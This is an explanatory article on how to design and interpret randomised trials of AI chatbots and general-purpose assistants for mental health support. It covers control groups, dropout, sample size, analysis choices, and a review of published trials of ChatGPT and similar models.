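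Some chatbots outperform active controls. Im and Woo describe a one-week trial with 148 Chinese students in which XiaoE, a therapy chatbot, reduced depression more than either an e-book or a generic chatbot. Bell and colleagues give effect sizes of 1.27 and 0.54 for the two comparisons. One week is very short, but the generic chatbot is an unusually useful control because it also replied to the students.

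### What a pilot without a control group can't show

Ash's developer, Slingshot AI, and researchers at New York University and the University of Washington followed 299 US adults who used Ash in everyday life. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that depression had improved by 0.93 standard deviations after ten weeks and anxiety by 0.79, and that most of the gain remained after a year. The depression figure is slightly higher than Therabot's 0.85, but the two aren't directly comparable because Therabot's is a difference between two groups. Ash's is a change within one group, so it includes any improvement due to natural recovery, expectation or attention.

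Natural recovery is a particular concern in this study because participants needed a score of at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 to join, so many probably joined during a bad spell. They also needed at least one follow-up assessment, which excluded anyone who left before then, perhaps because Ash had not helped. Only five of the 217 people assessed at six weeks had become worse on the PHQ-9, but that count leaves out the 82 participants who were not assessed at that point.

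Hull and colleagues recognise the problem and compare their results with figures from other research. Their participants' results exceeded both the average improvement of 0.28 reported for digital placebos and the 12.5% rate at which depression goes away without treatment. This is better than no comparison, but the people in those studies differed in how ill they were and how they were recruited. Initial severity matters especially because Hosono and colleagues found that it helped explain how much sham groups improved, and Ash users started with an average PHQ-9 score of 15.5. Hosono and colleagues also found that depression in sham groups improved by an average of 0.44, well above 0.28.

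People who used Ash more also tended to improve more. Ash might have helped them, or people who were already recovering might have had more energy to keep using it. The pilot could show that some people would use such a product for months, and what Ash said to them, but not how many of the 299 people would have done just as well without it.

### Building a convincing sham

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, prefers randomised trials in this field because people in mental health studies often improve when given a placebo. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a discussion document for an advisory committee, describes a sham or active control that matches the product in everything except its specific therapeutic element.

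Both groups should use their product equally often and for equally long, and find it equally easy to use. The sham should have similar content, sound, images and game features, "minus the intervention". Participants should not be able to tell which version they have (*blinding*), and someone independent should check that the blinding works before the main trial begins. Staff should give both groups comparable training.

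*Evaluating the Effectiveness of InsightApp for Anxiety, Valued Action, and Psychological Resilience* reports a trial that compared InsightApp with a sham app. The real app coached people to notice and reason about their own thoughts. The sham replaced the coaching with questions about personality and preferences, a spatial memory game, and a standard attention test called the Stroop task. Both groups had an app to use, a goal of feeling better, and a reason to think the app would help, so a difference in their outcomes would point to the coaching.

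Shams differ in how much of the treatment they remove. Hosono and colleagues found that most replaced the therapeutic part with something neutral, such as general health information, and some deleted it. Others kept a weaker version of the treatment or substituted a different one. One trial's sham replaced trauma therapy with stress-reduction training, which might well help. A product that does no better than a control like that may still be useful.

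An app can still show an effect when tested against a demanding control. Somzz delivers cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, a structured treatment that includes limiting time in bed. Researchers in South Korea tested the app in 98 adults against a reduced version with advice on sleep habits. Im and Woo report a large improvement in insomnia but no significant effect on depression or anxiety. Somzz had a specific target and a treatment that the researchers could identify and leave out of the reduced version.

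### The therapeutic element of an open-ended assistant

In *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*, Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues (2026) sorted the contents of apps from 169 trials into 34 elements. Scheduling activities, facing feared situations and changing the cues that set off a habit were among those most closely linked to improvement. ChatGPT and Claude have no such separable parts, since an assistant might suggest any of these techniques to one user and none to the next.

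Even for a purpose-built chatbot, designing a sham version requires guessing which components produce the benefit. Hull and colleagues divided conversations with Ash, one such chatbot, into short segments and found empathic validation (acknowledging the person's feelings) in 97% of them. Help with seeing a situation differently appeared in 46%, and encouragement to become more active in 32%. If these techniques produce the benefit, a sham that keeps only the empathy would be a fair comparison. If the empathy produces it, the sham would have to leave the empathy out, and would then be so cold that participants would soon guess they had the sham.

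Researchers could still test specific hypotheses. They could give one group the normal assistant and another the same model with instructions to listen sympathetically but never suggest a coping technique. If both groups did equally well, the techniques would have added little, though the listening might have helped a great deal. Researchers could also keep the assistant unchanged and change the topic, as in the British trial whose control group talked to GPT-4o about hobbies. That design keeps the time spent, the interface and the novelty the same while removing the personal advice.

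It is also unclear whether attention should count as a placebo. Drug trials control for a nurse's kindness because it isn't an effect of the drug. But when a lonely person writes to an assistant, an attentive reply may be most of what they want. A sham that also replies attentively would provide the same benefit, so the trial would show no effect even if the assistant had helped.

Controlling for attention matters most when a company claims that its product treats depression. If any pleasant app would do as well, the claim is misleading, and people might give up a better treatment because of it. Benefits that come from expectation may also fade as the novelty wears off. When a general assistant is marketed without such a claim, users and public health officials mainly need to know whether people end up better off than they otherwise would have been. Answering that requires a comparison with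 people who carry on with their lives as usual, and any benefit from attention should count. A sham control is more useful to developers who want to learn which part of the assistant to improve.

### Matching the comparison to the question

"Usual habits" means that people carry on as normal, without a promise of later access that might make them wait. This is the most realistic alternative for support use, but it covers anything from weekly therapy to nothing, so researchers have to record what people do. Comparisons with usual care can also give mixed results. Im and Woo describe a six-week trial of Woebot, an older purpose-built chatbot, with 192 women who had recently given birth. PHQ-9 depression scores improved more with Woebot than with usual care, but a postnatal depression scale and an anxiety measure showed no significant difference.

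Journaling is a good active control for an assistant because it also involves putting a worry into words, and it needs no new software. Participants can't be blinded to which activity they get, and those who signed up to try AI may resent being assigned to journal. After telling participants their assignment, researchers should ask how much they expect the activity to help. If the assistant group expects far more benefit, journaling has controlled for time spent but not for expectations.

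Adding a journaling group to a trial that already has a usual-habits group separates the effect of the chatbot's replies from the effects of writing, attention and expectation. In the invented example, the journaling group did 1 point better than the usual-habits group, which is the effect of those three together. The chatbot group did half a point better than the journaling group, which is the most that the replies added if expectations were equal. Detecting a difference that small takes many more participants.

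A human peer is the right comparison if assistants are replacing conversations with friends. The little evidence that exists mostly concerns professionals. Du and colleagues found three studies that compared language-model chatbots with human help for anxiety, and the confidence interval ran from −2.22 to 4.12, which is consistent with a large advantage for either. In any comparison with a person or a purpose-built chatbot, a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the assistant is as good. Researchers have to state beforehand how much worse the assistant could be and still be acceptable, then recruit enough people to rule out a larger difference.

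| Question | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is being offered the assistant now better than being offered nothing yet? | Nothing (a waitlist) | Waiting may delay other help and exaggerate the benefit |
| Are people better off with the assistant than they would otherwise be? | Usual habits | Habits vary widely, and expectations differ between groups |
| Do the assistant's replies add anything to putting a worry into words? | Journaling | Journaling may help in itself, and people may expect less of it |
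| Can the assistant stand in for talking to someone? | A human peer | Peers differ in skill, and are rarely available at any hour |
| Does a general assistant do as well as a product designed for support? | A purpose-built chatbot | If the two come out equal, both may be useless |

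## Planning for low use and dropout, and setting the sample size

A trial with sensible outcomes and the right comparison group can still fail because participants barely use the product or stop answering questionnaires. Only the second problem causes missing data, since someone who deletes the app can still fill in every questionnaire.

Participants can keep answering surveys even when their use of a product drops sharply. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) gave 322 US adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression a therapy app with a generative chatbot, Limbic Care, and gave another 218 a digital workbook with the same exercises. The researchers paid participants to answer weekly surveys but not to use either product. Between the first week and the sixth, average time in the app fell from 21 minutes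 to 5, and average time with the workbook fell from 7 minutes to 30 seconds. Yet 83% of both groups answered the last survey.

Some published figures don't separate people who stopped using the assistant from people who didn't complete the surveys. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, studied 348 active users of Clare, a mental health chatbot. Only 15.2% qualified for the four-week analysis and 6.0% for the eight-week one. To qualify, people had to both keep using Clare and complete the surveys, so we can't tell from these percentages how many stopped using the chatbot.

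Following people who stop using an assistant is worthwhile. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service. About a year later, 439 answered again, including 108 who had stopped using chatbots. Because these 108 stayed in the study, the analysis could include them as people with zero use.

### How many people stay

Most people who install a mental health app soon stop opening it. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) reports on 93 popular Android apps, using data from 2017 and 2018. For the median app, 3.9% of new users opened it on day 15 after installation and 3.3% on day 30. These daily figures would often miss someone who used an app only at weekends, but they are still very low. Baumel and colleagues expected trials to show more use, because trials attract committed volunteers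 and often offer reminders, payment and contact with staff.

In the 169 app trials that Kraiss and colleagues analysed, average dropout was 28.0% in the app groups and 23.7% in the comparison groups. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) pooled 41 chatbot trials, most of which predate today's generative products. About 18% of people given a chatbot missed the final assessment in trials of up to eight weeks, and 27% did in longer ones.

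Jabir and colleagues also found that people given a chatbot were more likely to drop out than people in the comparison groups, and the difference was clear in the longer trials. *Patient Engagement with Conversational Agents in Health Applications 2016–2022*, which pooled 14 trials, found no difference. The choice of comparison group may explain part of this disagreement, because people on a waitlist have a reason to stay until they get the product. Jabir and colleagues found higher dropout from chatbot groups in trials with waitlists.

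Newer figures for generative chatbots depend heavily on which users the researchers count at the start. *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, 2026) reports that 69.4% of 5,082 users of an app called Mental came back after their first session. All 5,082 had paid for the app, and the analysis left out 10,224 US users who had not. Users averaged 11.8 sessions with a standard deviation of 42.5, so a small number of people accounted for much of the use.

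Studies that count from the first offer show much lower use and retention. *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (Pinna, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) reports that counsellors at a Swiss university offered the chatbot to 100 students. Of these, 47 accepted, 42 completed the first survey, 20 used the chatbot enough to be included in the analysis, and 6 answered the follow-up survey. The researchers hadn't collected email addresses, so they couldn't send reminders. In *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health*, only 327 of the 858 participants assigned to a chatbot opened it.

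Researchers planning a three-month trial can reasonably assume that 30% of answers will be missing. *Differential attrition and engagement in randomized controlled trials*, a review of workplace mental health trials, advises researchers to expect to lose a quarter to a third of participants.

### When people already have the product

Low use is a common problem in trials of therapy apps, but many participants in trials of general assistants already use them before the trial begins. Fang and colleagues report that 47% of participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial had already been typing to ChatGPT at least a few times a week. Low use is also less worrying than in therapy app trials, because a man who asks an assistant once how to apologise to his brother, and then does it, may have had all the help he needed. Heavy use deserves more attention, since dependence or lost contact with friends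 would probably develop over many hours of conversation.

It is nearly impossible to keep the comparison group away from assistants. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with a therapy chatbot called ChatMind and with no intervention. The researchers told the no-intervention group not to use any chatbot for psychological help for three weeks. That instruction is hard to enforce when people already have chatbots on their phones, and it would be harder to enforce in a longer trial.

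Excluding people who break the rule makes the problem worse. McFadyen and colleagues removed nine people, only 4% of their workbook group, because they had been exposed to both products. In a trial of ChatGPT, the same policy might remove a fifth of the comparison group, especially people with something troubling to talk about. Researchers should keep everyone, measure support use in both groups, and plan the trial around the difference. If 60% of one group and 20% of the other use an assistant for support, assignment has changed use by 40 percentage points.

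### Paying or requiring people to chat

Researchers can widen that difference by paying or instructing participants, but they are then studying a different kind of use. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 2026) paid participants $50 for each week in which they chatted for at least an hour. After two weeks, 95% were still in the study, and the median participant had chatted for 142 minutes. The researchers warn that these figures don't estimate voluntary use.

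Fang and colleagues asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages from 1 to 28. An average so close to the requirement suggests that many people stopped once they had met it. The trial is therefore better evidence about a short daily task than about irregular use, such as talking for two hours after an argument and then not at all for two weeks.

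Requiring use also removes people's choice of where to seek support, and that choice seems to matter. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned them a partner at random. After a five-minute conversation, people rated AI support above human support only if they had said they preferred AI. If wellbeing follows the same pattern, a trial that makes everyone chat with an AI will underestimate the benefit to people who choose to.

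Requiring participants to use the assistant may also create new habits. Shi and colleagues found that daily conversations in a 28-day study with OpenAI shifted participants' preferences towards AI and away from people, though only when the conversations were personal. A trial of ordinary support use should pay people for answering surveys and let them decide whether and how much to chat. Required use suits a narrower question, such as whether half an hour a day of personal conversation is safe.

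### Why heavy and light users can't be compared fairly

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but participants then decide how much to use the product. Comparing heavy with light users therefore brings back the confounding that the trial was meant to remove. Such comparisons have also produced opposite results, with heavier users doing worse in the ChatGPT trial but improving more in Hull and colleagues' study of Ash.

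Both patterns could appear even if neither product had any effect, since loneliness can cause heavy use and recovery can give people the energy to keep going. Adjusting for how people felt at the start doesn't solve this, because later events, such as a bereavement in the second week, can change both use and mood.

The Limbic Care trial shows how such comparisons can mislead. In both groups, people who spent more time with their materials improved faster. McFadyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the materials had helped and that the improvement was more than regression to the mean. But people assigned to the app spent 3.8 times as long on it as the workbook group spent on theirs, and their symptoms improved no more. If time alone produced the improvement, the app group should have done better. Motivated people may have both used their materials for longer and recovered faster, or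 a minute with the app may have helped less than a minute with the workbook.

To learn whether the amount of use matters, researchers have to randomise it, for example by giving some participants a daily time limit. They should then compare everyone assigned to the limit, including people who found a way round it, with everyone else.

### Three answers from the same trial

In this invented trial, researchers encourage 1,000 people to use an assistant for support and leave another 1,000 to their usual habits. Three months later they measure wellbeing with the WHO-5, where higher scores are better. The scores have a standard deviation of 20.

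| How people behave | Share of each group | Average score if encouraged | Average score if not encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the assistant for support either way | 20% | 50 | 50 |
| Use it for support only if encouraged | 40% | 60 | 55 |
| Don't use it for support either way | 40% | 65 | 65 |
| Everyone | 100% | 60 | 58 |

The intention-to-treat comparison, between everyone encouraged and everyone not encouraged, gives a difference of 2 points, an effect size of 0.1.

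A *per-protocol* analysis keeps only people who did what the researchers intended. The encouraged people who used the assistant average only 56.7 because they include the unhappy fifth who would have used it anyway. The unencouraged people who did not use it average 60. The assistant therefore appears to lower scores by 3.3 points, although encouragement made nobody worse off.

The *complier-average effect* is the effect on people who use the assistant only because of their assignment. Encouragement raised use from 20% to 60%, so researchers divide the 2-point difference by 0.4 and get 5 points, the true effect in the second row. They don't need to know which individuals belong in that row.

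The calculation assumes that encouragement affects wellbeing only by getting people to use the assistant. A kind weekly message from the researchers could violate this assumption by improving wellbeing directly. The calculation also assumes that nobody does the opposite of what their assignment suggests. If encouragement makes existing users chat for longer, the formula wrongly attributes any effect of those extra hours to the new users. Even when the assumptions hold, the 5-point benefit does not measure the effect on people who would use the assistant anyway, who are the least happy group in the example and probably the one a regulator would worry about most.

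Intention-to-treat should be the main analysis, reported alongside the complier-average effect. Kuta and colleagues made intention-to-treat their primary analysis because dropout seemed to differ between groups. ChatMind did slightly better than ChatGPT on depression in that analysis and slightly worse in the per-protocol analysis. Neither difference was significant, but the ranking depended on which participants were included.

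### When answers are missing

An intention-to-treat analysis needs an outcome for everyone, and the people who don't answer often differ from those who do. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, 51 of 285 participants had dropped out by the one-month follow-up. They started with an average PHQ-9 depression score of 9.6, compared with 7.0 for those who stayed, and significantly more of them came from the chatbot group. Kraiss and colleagues judged that only 47% of the app trials they reviewed had a low risk of bias from dropout.

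Researchers can calculate how far missing answers could change a result. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to each group and loses 30% of each. People count as improved if their WHO-5 score rises by at least 12 points. Of the 700 who answer in each group, 350 improve with the assistant and 280 without it.

| Assumption about the 300 missing people in each group | Improved with assistant | Improved without | Difference |
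|---|---|---|---|
| They did as well as those who answered | 50% | 40% | +10 points |
| Best case: all improved with the assistant, none without | 65% | 28% | +37 points |
| Worst case: none improved with the assistant, all without | 35% | 58% | −23 points |

The range is 60 percentage points wide because its width is the sum of the shares of people missing from the two groups. Recruiting ten times as many people would not narrow it, but losing only 5% of each group would reduce it to 10 points.

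The extreme cases are far-fetched, so researchers should also report how different the missing people would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose 40% of the missing people in the comparison group improved, the same share as among those who answered. The assistant's advantage would then disappear if only 50 of its 300 missing users, or 17%, had improved. Half of the assistant users who answered improved, so readers would want a reason to believe in so large a gap, such as evidence that people stopped answering when they became distressed.

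Most trials instead use a statistical model to account for missing answers. McFadyen and colleagues assumed that answers were *missing at random*, which means that people with the same earlier scores and characteristics would have had similar outcomes whether or not they answered. Frequent measurement makes this assumption more plausible, because the model can use a person's last few scores before they left. But the observed data can't confirm the assumption, because testing it directly would require the missing answers.

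Preventing dropout is better than modelling it. Researchers can keep the final survey short and pay participants well to complete it. They can also try hard to reach a random sample of nonrespondents by phone, to estimate how the rest are doing.

### How many people a trial needs

For a trial that compares the averages of two equal groups, the number needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

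where d is the effect size. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 comes from 80% *power*, which is an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. An effect of 0.2 therefore requires about 400 people per group and an effect of 0.1 about 1,600, because halving the effect quadruples the number.

An effect of 0.1 is small but can matter. On the WHO-5 it is about 2 points, which is the average change if one person in six gains 12 points and everyone else stays the same. If only 30 million people use ChatGPT for support, one in six is 5 million people.

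Researchers increase the sample size to account for dropout and low use. If they expect 30% of participants not to answer the final survey, they divide the sample size by 0.7. If assignment changes use by only 40 percentage points, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.4 × d. Because the sample size formula divides by the square of the effect size, they then multiply the sample size by 1/0.4², or 6.25.

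| Effect on people whose use changes (d) | Per group, if assignment changes everyone's use | With 30% missing | If assignment changes use by 40 points | With 30% missing as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 180 | 250 | 1,100 | 1,600 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 570 | 2,500 | 3,600 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 2,300 | 10,000 | 14,300 |

Applying the 6.25 multiplier to an effect size that already includes non-users would adjust for them twice. In the invented trial, the effect was 0.25 among people whose use changed and 0.1 across the whole group. Using 0.25 with the multiplier or 0.1 without it gives 1,600 people per group before allowing for dropout.

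The formula also assumes that scores vary equally in both groups and that participants don't influence one another. Dividing by 0.7 makes up for the lost precision, but it doesn't remove the bias that missing answers can cause. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the starting score cuts the required sample by 0.6², or 36%.

The effect size, d, is the hardest input to choose, and borrowed values are often too high. Kuta and colleagues based their plan on a trial of therapy delivered by people and used an effect size of 1.24. Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 38 times as many participants as detecting one of 1.24. McFadyen and colleagues based their planning figure on a comparison of patients who had chosen to install Limbic Care with patients who had never logged in, so it had the same self-selection problem as a comparison of heavy and light users.

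Most universities couldn't run a trial with 14,300 people per group, but a company with a billion users could. Reyes-Portillo, So and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI–Powered Mental Wellness Chatbot for College Student Mental Wellness*, paid students $20 per survey. At that rate, three surveys for all 28,600 participants would cost at most $1.7 million. Increasing the difference in use between the groups is cheaper than recruiting more people. If assignment changed use by 60 percentage points instead of 40, the multiplier would fall from 6.25 to 2.8. Recruiting people who don't yet use an assistant for support would help, though the result would then apply to newcomers.

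### Planning for subgroups

An assistant might help mildly stressed people and harm very lonely ones, so researchers will want separate results for each group. Detecting an effect of 0.2 within a subgroup takes about 400 of its members in each arm. If very lonely people are a tenth of participants, each arm needs about 4,000 people before any adjustment for dropout or low use.

Showing that the effect differs between subgroups is even harder. If each subgroup is half the sample, each subgroup's estimate has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the two estimates has four times the variance. So detecting a difference of 0.2 between the two subgroups' effects takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.2.

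Cachia and colleagues tested whether the effects of Flourish varied with students' demographics or initial mental health and found no significant differences after correcting for multiple tests. By the same simple formula, their trial of 486 people had 80% power only to detect a difference in effect of about 0.5 standard deviations between two equal subgroups, although its repeated measurements may have helped somewhat. The result is therefore weak evidence that the app works equally well for everyone. Researchers should name one or two subgroups in advance and define them using characteristics recorded before assignment, such as loneliness or previous support use. Defining subgroups by amount of use during the trial would reintroduce the confounding.

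### Ruling out a meaningful effect

An *equivalence test* can show that any difference between groups is too small to matter, which a non-significant result alone can't do. Researchers set a margin beforehand, the largest effect they would consider unimportant, and conclude that any effect is unimportant if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that margin of zero. If the true effect is zero, a study needs about 17/m² people per group for 80% power, where m is the margin in standard deviations. A margin of 0.1 requires about 1,700 people per group.

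The margin should be much smaller than the smallest change that matters to one person. With a 12-point margin on the WHO-5, an average gain of 10 points would count as unimportant, even if half the users had gained 20 points and the rest had not changed.

The Limbic Care trial found no significant difference between the app and the workbook, and its confidence intervals show that the two had nearly the same effect on symptoms. McFadyen and colleagues give intervals for the weekly difference between the groups. Assuming steady change over six weeks, these rule out a gap of more than about 0.8 points on the GAD-7 anxiety scale or 0.9 on the PHQ-9. Because the trial had no untreated group, it can't show whether either the app or the workbook helped.

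*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) gives an even more precise estimate, comparing a month of emotional conversations with AI against a single exposure. The difference in emotional health was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.07. A sizeable average benefit or harm from the extra conversations is therefore unlikely, at least over a month.

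Low uptake weakens such conclusions. If assignment changes use by 40 percentage points, an intention-to-treat effect within 0.1 is compatible with an effect of up to 0.25 on the people whose use changed. If uptake is ignored, a company could claim to have proved its assistant harmless by running a trial in which hardly anyone changed how much they used it.

### Model updates during the trial

Participants in a long trial may not all use the same product. Kuta and colleagues' ChatGPT group started with GPT-4o, but the app switched people to a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, when they reached their message limit. The heaviest users therefore probably had more of their conversations with the weaker model. Graupensperger and colleagues deliberately changed their prototype between three successive groups of participants.

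Researchers can freeze the model, as Pinna and colleagues did with Safespace. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the tested version may be obsolete by the time the study is published. Schäfer and colleagues finished collecting data on Clare in April 2024 and published them in November 2026. Letting the assistant update normally gives a result for the product as people use it, averaged over several versions.

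If the question is whether people are better off with a general assistant, it is better to let the assistant update normally during the trial. Researchers should record which model each participant used and when, and keep assigning people to both groups throughout recruitment. Each version's users then have a comparison group from the same weeks, so the effects of exams or holidays aren't mistaken for effects of an update. Comparing one version with another is a subgroup comparison, and a trial only just large enough to measure the average effect will rarely be large enough for that.

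## Running a randomised trial of a general-purpose assistant

The main randomised trials of general-purpose assistants lasted between 20 minutes and four weeks, and in most of them researchers told people how often to chat. None closely resembles months of ordinary support use. Researchers also randomised different things, including the topic of conversation, the model's manner and access to AI, so each trial measures a different effect.

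### Nine versions of ChatGPT, and no group without it

The best-known trial is by Fang and colleagues, a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They assigned 981 people to nine conditions for four weeks by combining three ways of talking to GPT-4o with three kinds of topic. Participants typed, spoke to a neutral, professional voice, or spoke to a more expressive "engaging" one. Some could discuss anything, while others got a daily prompt that was either personal, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, or non-personal, such as how historical events shaped technology.

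Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely on average and socialised slightly less. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

Comparisons between the nine conditions are more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to them. People who used either voice ended up less lonely, less dependent on the chatbot and less prone to problematic use than people who typed. The differences were small. The largest was for dependence with the engaging voice, with a coefficient of 0.11, or about 0.15 standard deviations if the coefficient is in points on the five-point scale.

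Even these differences are uncertain, because the analysis adjusted for how long people chatted each day, which depended partly on the condition. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.6 and engaging-voice users 6.2. Text users who chatted for five minutes a day were therefore above their group's average, while voice users who chatted for the same time were below theirs. People who chatted more than others in this trial tended to end up lonelier and more dependent, perhaps because of what was happening in their lives, so the adjustment could make voice look better than text even if the mode made no difference.

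The same problem affects the results for topics. People given personal prompts chatted for less time than people who chose their own topics (5.1 minutes versus 6.0), so adjusting for daily use would tend to make the personal-prompt group look worse. That might explain why they seemed slightly lonelier, but not why they seemed less dependent. Comparing the groups as assigned, without this adjustment, would avoid the bias.

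The trial became known mainly for the link between heavier use and worse outcomes, which is only a correlation because the researchers didn't randomise how much participants used the assistant. Critics add that five minutes a day seems unlikely to cause much loneliness. They also object to using the free-choice group as the baseline, because its conversations mixed personal and non-personal topics.

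Those objections are reasonable. The critics also argue that Fang and colleagues should have analysed changes in loneliness instead of final scores, because people who started out lonely may have chatted more. This is less convincing because the analysis already adjusted for initial loneliness, though not for events during the trial. The critics would treat the average fall in loneliness as the main result, but without a comparison group, that fall is no better evidence of benefit than the correlation is of harm.

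### ChatGPT compared with no chatbot

Kuta and colleagues included the missing group, but their trial was much smaller. They recruited 185 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment and analysed 147. For three weeks, 44 had sessions with the therapy chatbot ChatMind, 60 talked to ChatGPT, and 43 only completed the questionnaires. The researchers told the ChatGPT group to talk to it as if it were an AI therapist, three times a week for at least ten minutes.

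Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than with no chatbot, an effect size of 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.82). This is the most encouraging result for a general assistant in these trials, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance and didn't correct it for multiple tests. Correcting for the four outcomes they measured would raise the p-value from 0.02 to about 0.08. The effects were smaller on a second depression scale (0.12), anxiety (0.27) and wellbeing (0.20), and none of them was significant.

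The comparison group was also a waitlist in practice, because the researchers promised everyone access to ChatMind after the three weeks. Many participants probably had high hopes for AI, since the researchers recruited partly through a wellbeing app from ChatMind's parent company, and most participants began with a favourable view of AI therapy. Dropout was high, and the published figures conflict. According to the text, 92 of the 147 people completed the final survey, but a table lists 76 dropouts, which would leave 71.

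The difference between ChatGPT and ChatMind on the PHQ-9 was almost zero, with an interval from −0.46 to 0.39. This interval is too wide to show that a general assistant works as well as a purpose-built chatbot. The completion rates suggest that people may find ChatGPT easier to keep using, since 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all nine sessions, compared with 39% of the ChatMind group. Kuta and colleagues suggest that ChatMind's extra sign-up steps and more rigid sessions put people off.

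A still smaller pilot, *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (Sahab and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4 with and without supportive instructions among 60 Afghan women. Even with two groups of 30, a trial would have 80% power only for effects of about 0.73 standard deviations or more, and few changes to a chatbot's instructions are likely to have an effect that large. A pilot this size is better suited to finding out whether women in such circumstances will take part and keep talking to the chatbot.

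### Another person, or another topic

A lonely person who opens ChatGPT might otherwise have texted somebody. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) compared texting a person with texting a chatbot among 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another texted a chatbot called Sam, and a third wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

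Sam ran on GPT-4o mini and was instructed to be a friendly and supportive companion. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, and by about 2% among both those who texted Sam and those who kept a journal. Students exchanged eight to ten messages a day whether they texted a peer or Sam, so the difference between those two groups wasn't due to how much they wrote.

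Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the chatbot, Sam, did worse than the human peers even though its messages contained more empathy than theirs. But students expressed far less empathy towards Sam, and the researchers suspect that giving support helps to create a bond. A fellow student can also become a friend, and by the end a third of the students in the human group had swapped contact details.

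The pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, which may have helped them. Most participants weren't very lonely to begin with, so the result may not apply to people with nobody to talk to. With about 99 students in each group, the trial had 80% power only for effects of about 0.4 or more, or slightly smaller ones after adjusting for initial scores. The chatbot may therefore have helped a little more than journaling without the researchers detecting it. The evidence that a peer helped more than the chatbot is stronger than the evidence that the chatbot did nothing.

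Luettgau and colleagues varied the topic of conversation rather than the conversation partner. In their trial, run mostly by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, people had a single conversation with GPT-4o about either a personal problem or a hobby. At follow-up, the groups differed by −0.02 on a combined wellbeing score (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), so any lasting advantage of personal advice over a chat about hobbies was very small on average.

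The hobby group also helps to interpret how often people followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues found that 76% of people who discussed a problem followed GPT-4o's advice, but so did 60% of those who discussed a hobby. In both groups, people who followed the advice improved more than those who did not. The advice may have helped, or people who were ready to change something may have been more likely both to follow it and to improve.

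The hobby comparison group was just as useful for interpreting harm. Between 6% and 8% of participants had noticeably worse depression or anxiety at follow-up, with similar rates in every group. Without the hobby group, an observer might have attributed the worsening to the advice.

The team also varied GPT-4o's instructions within the advice group. Telling it to emphasise safety or suggest specific actions made no clear difference to wellbeing. Giving it each person's background and questionnaire answers raised the share who followed its advice from 74% to 78%, and wellbeing at follow-up was slightly higher (by 0.05). But people who received this personalised advice still did no better than the hobby group.

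Both groups talked to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. The version they used was also slightly safer than the public one, because a second model checked every reply and had GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful. After the trial, the researchers reviewed the blocked replies and concluded that 22 of the 2,302 participants would otherwise have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

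### Changing how the model behaves

Other researchers kept the activity the same and changed the assistant's personality. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how much the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B tried to form a relationship with the user. At the high end, it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have lived experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. At the low end, it was cold and formal.

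The researchers controlled this with a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it. They used five strengths from −1 to +1, where 0 left the model unchanged. Unlike a written instruction, a steering vector can be adjusted in small steps, and users can't easily override it by asking the model to behave differently. The team assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of the five versions and to either emotional or political topics. Participants chatted for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

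Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging than the colder ones, but the gap on a 100-point scale shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth as the novelty wore off. Their sadness when conversations ended grew over the month and averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. Neither emotional nor social health differed detectably. The intervals ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations for emotional health and from −0.02 to 0.10 for social health, so four weeks of a warmer model had little average effect on wellbeing in either direction.

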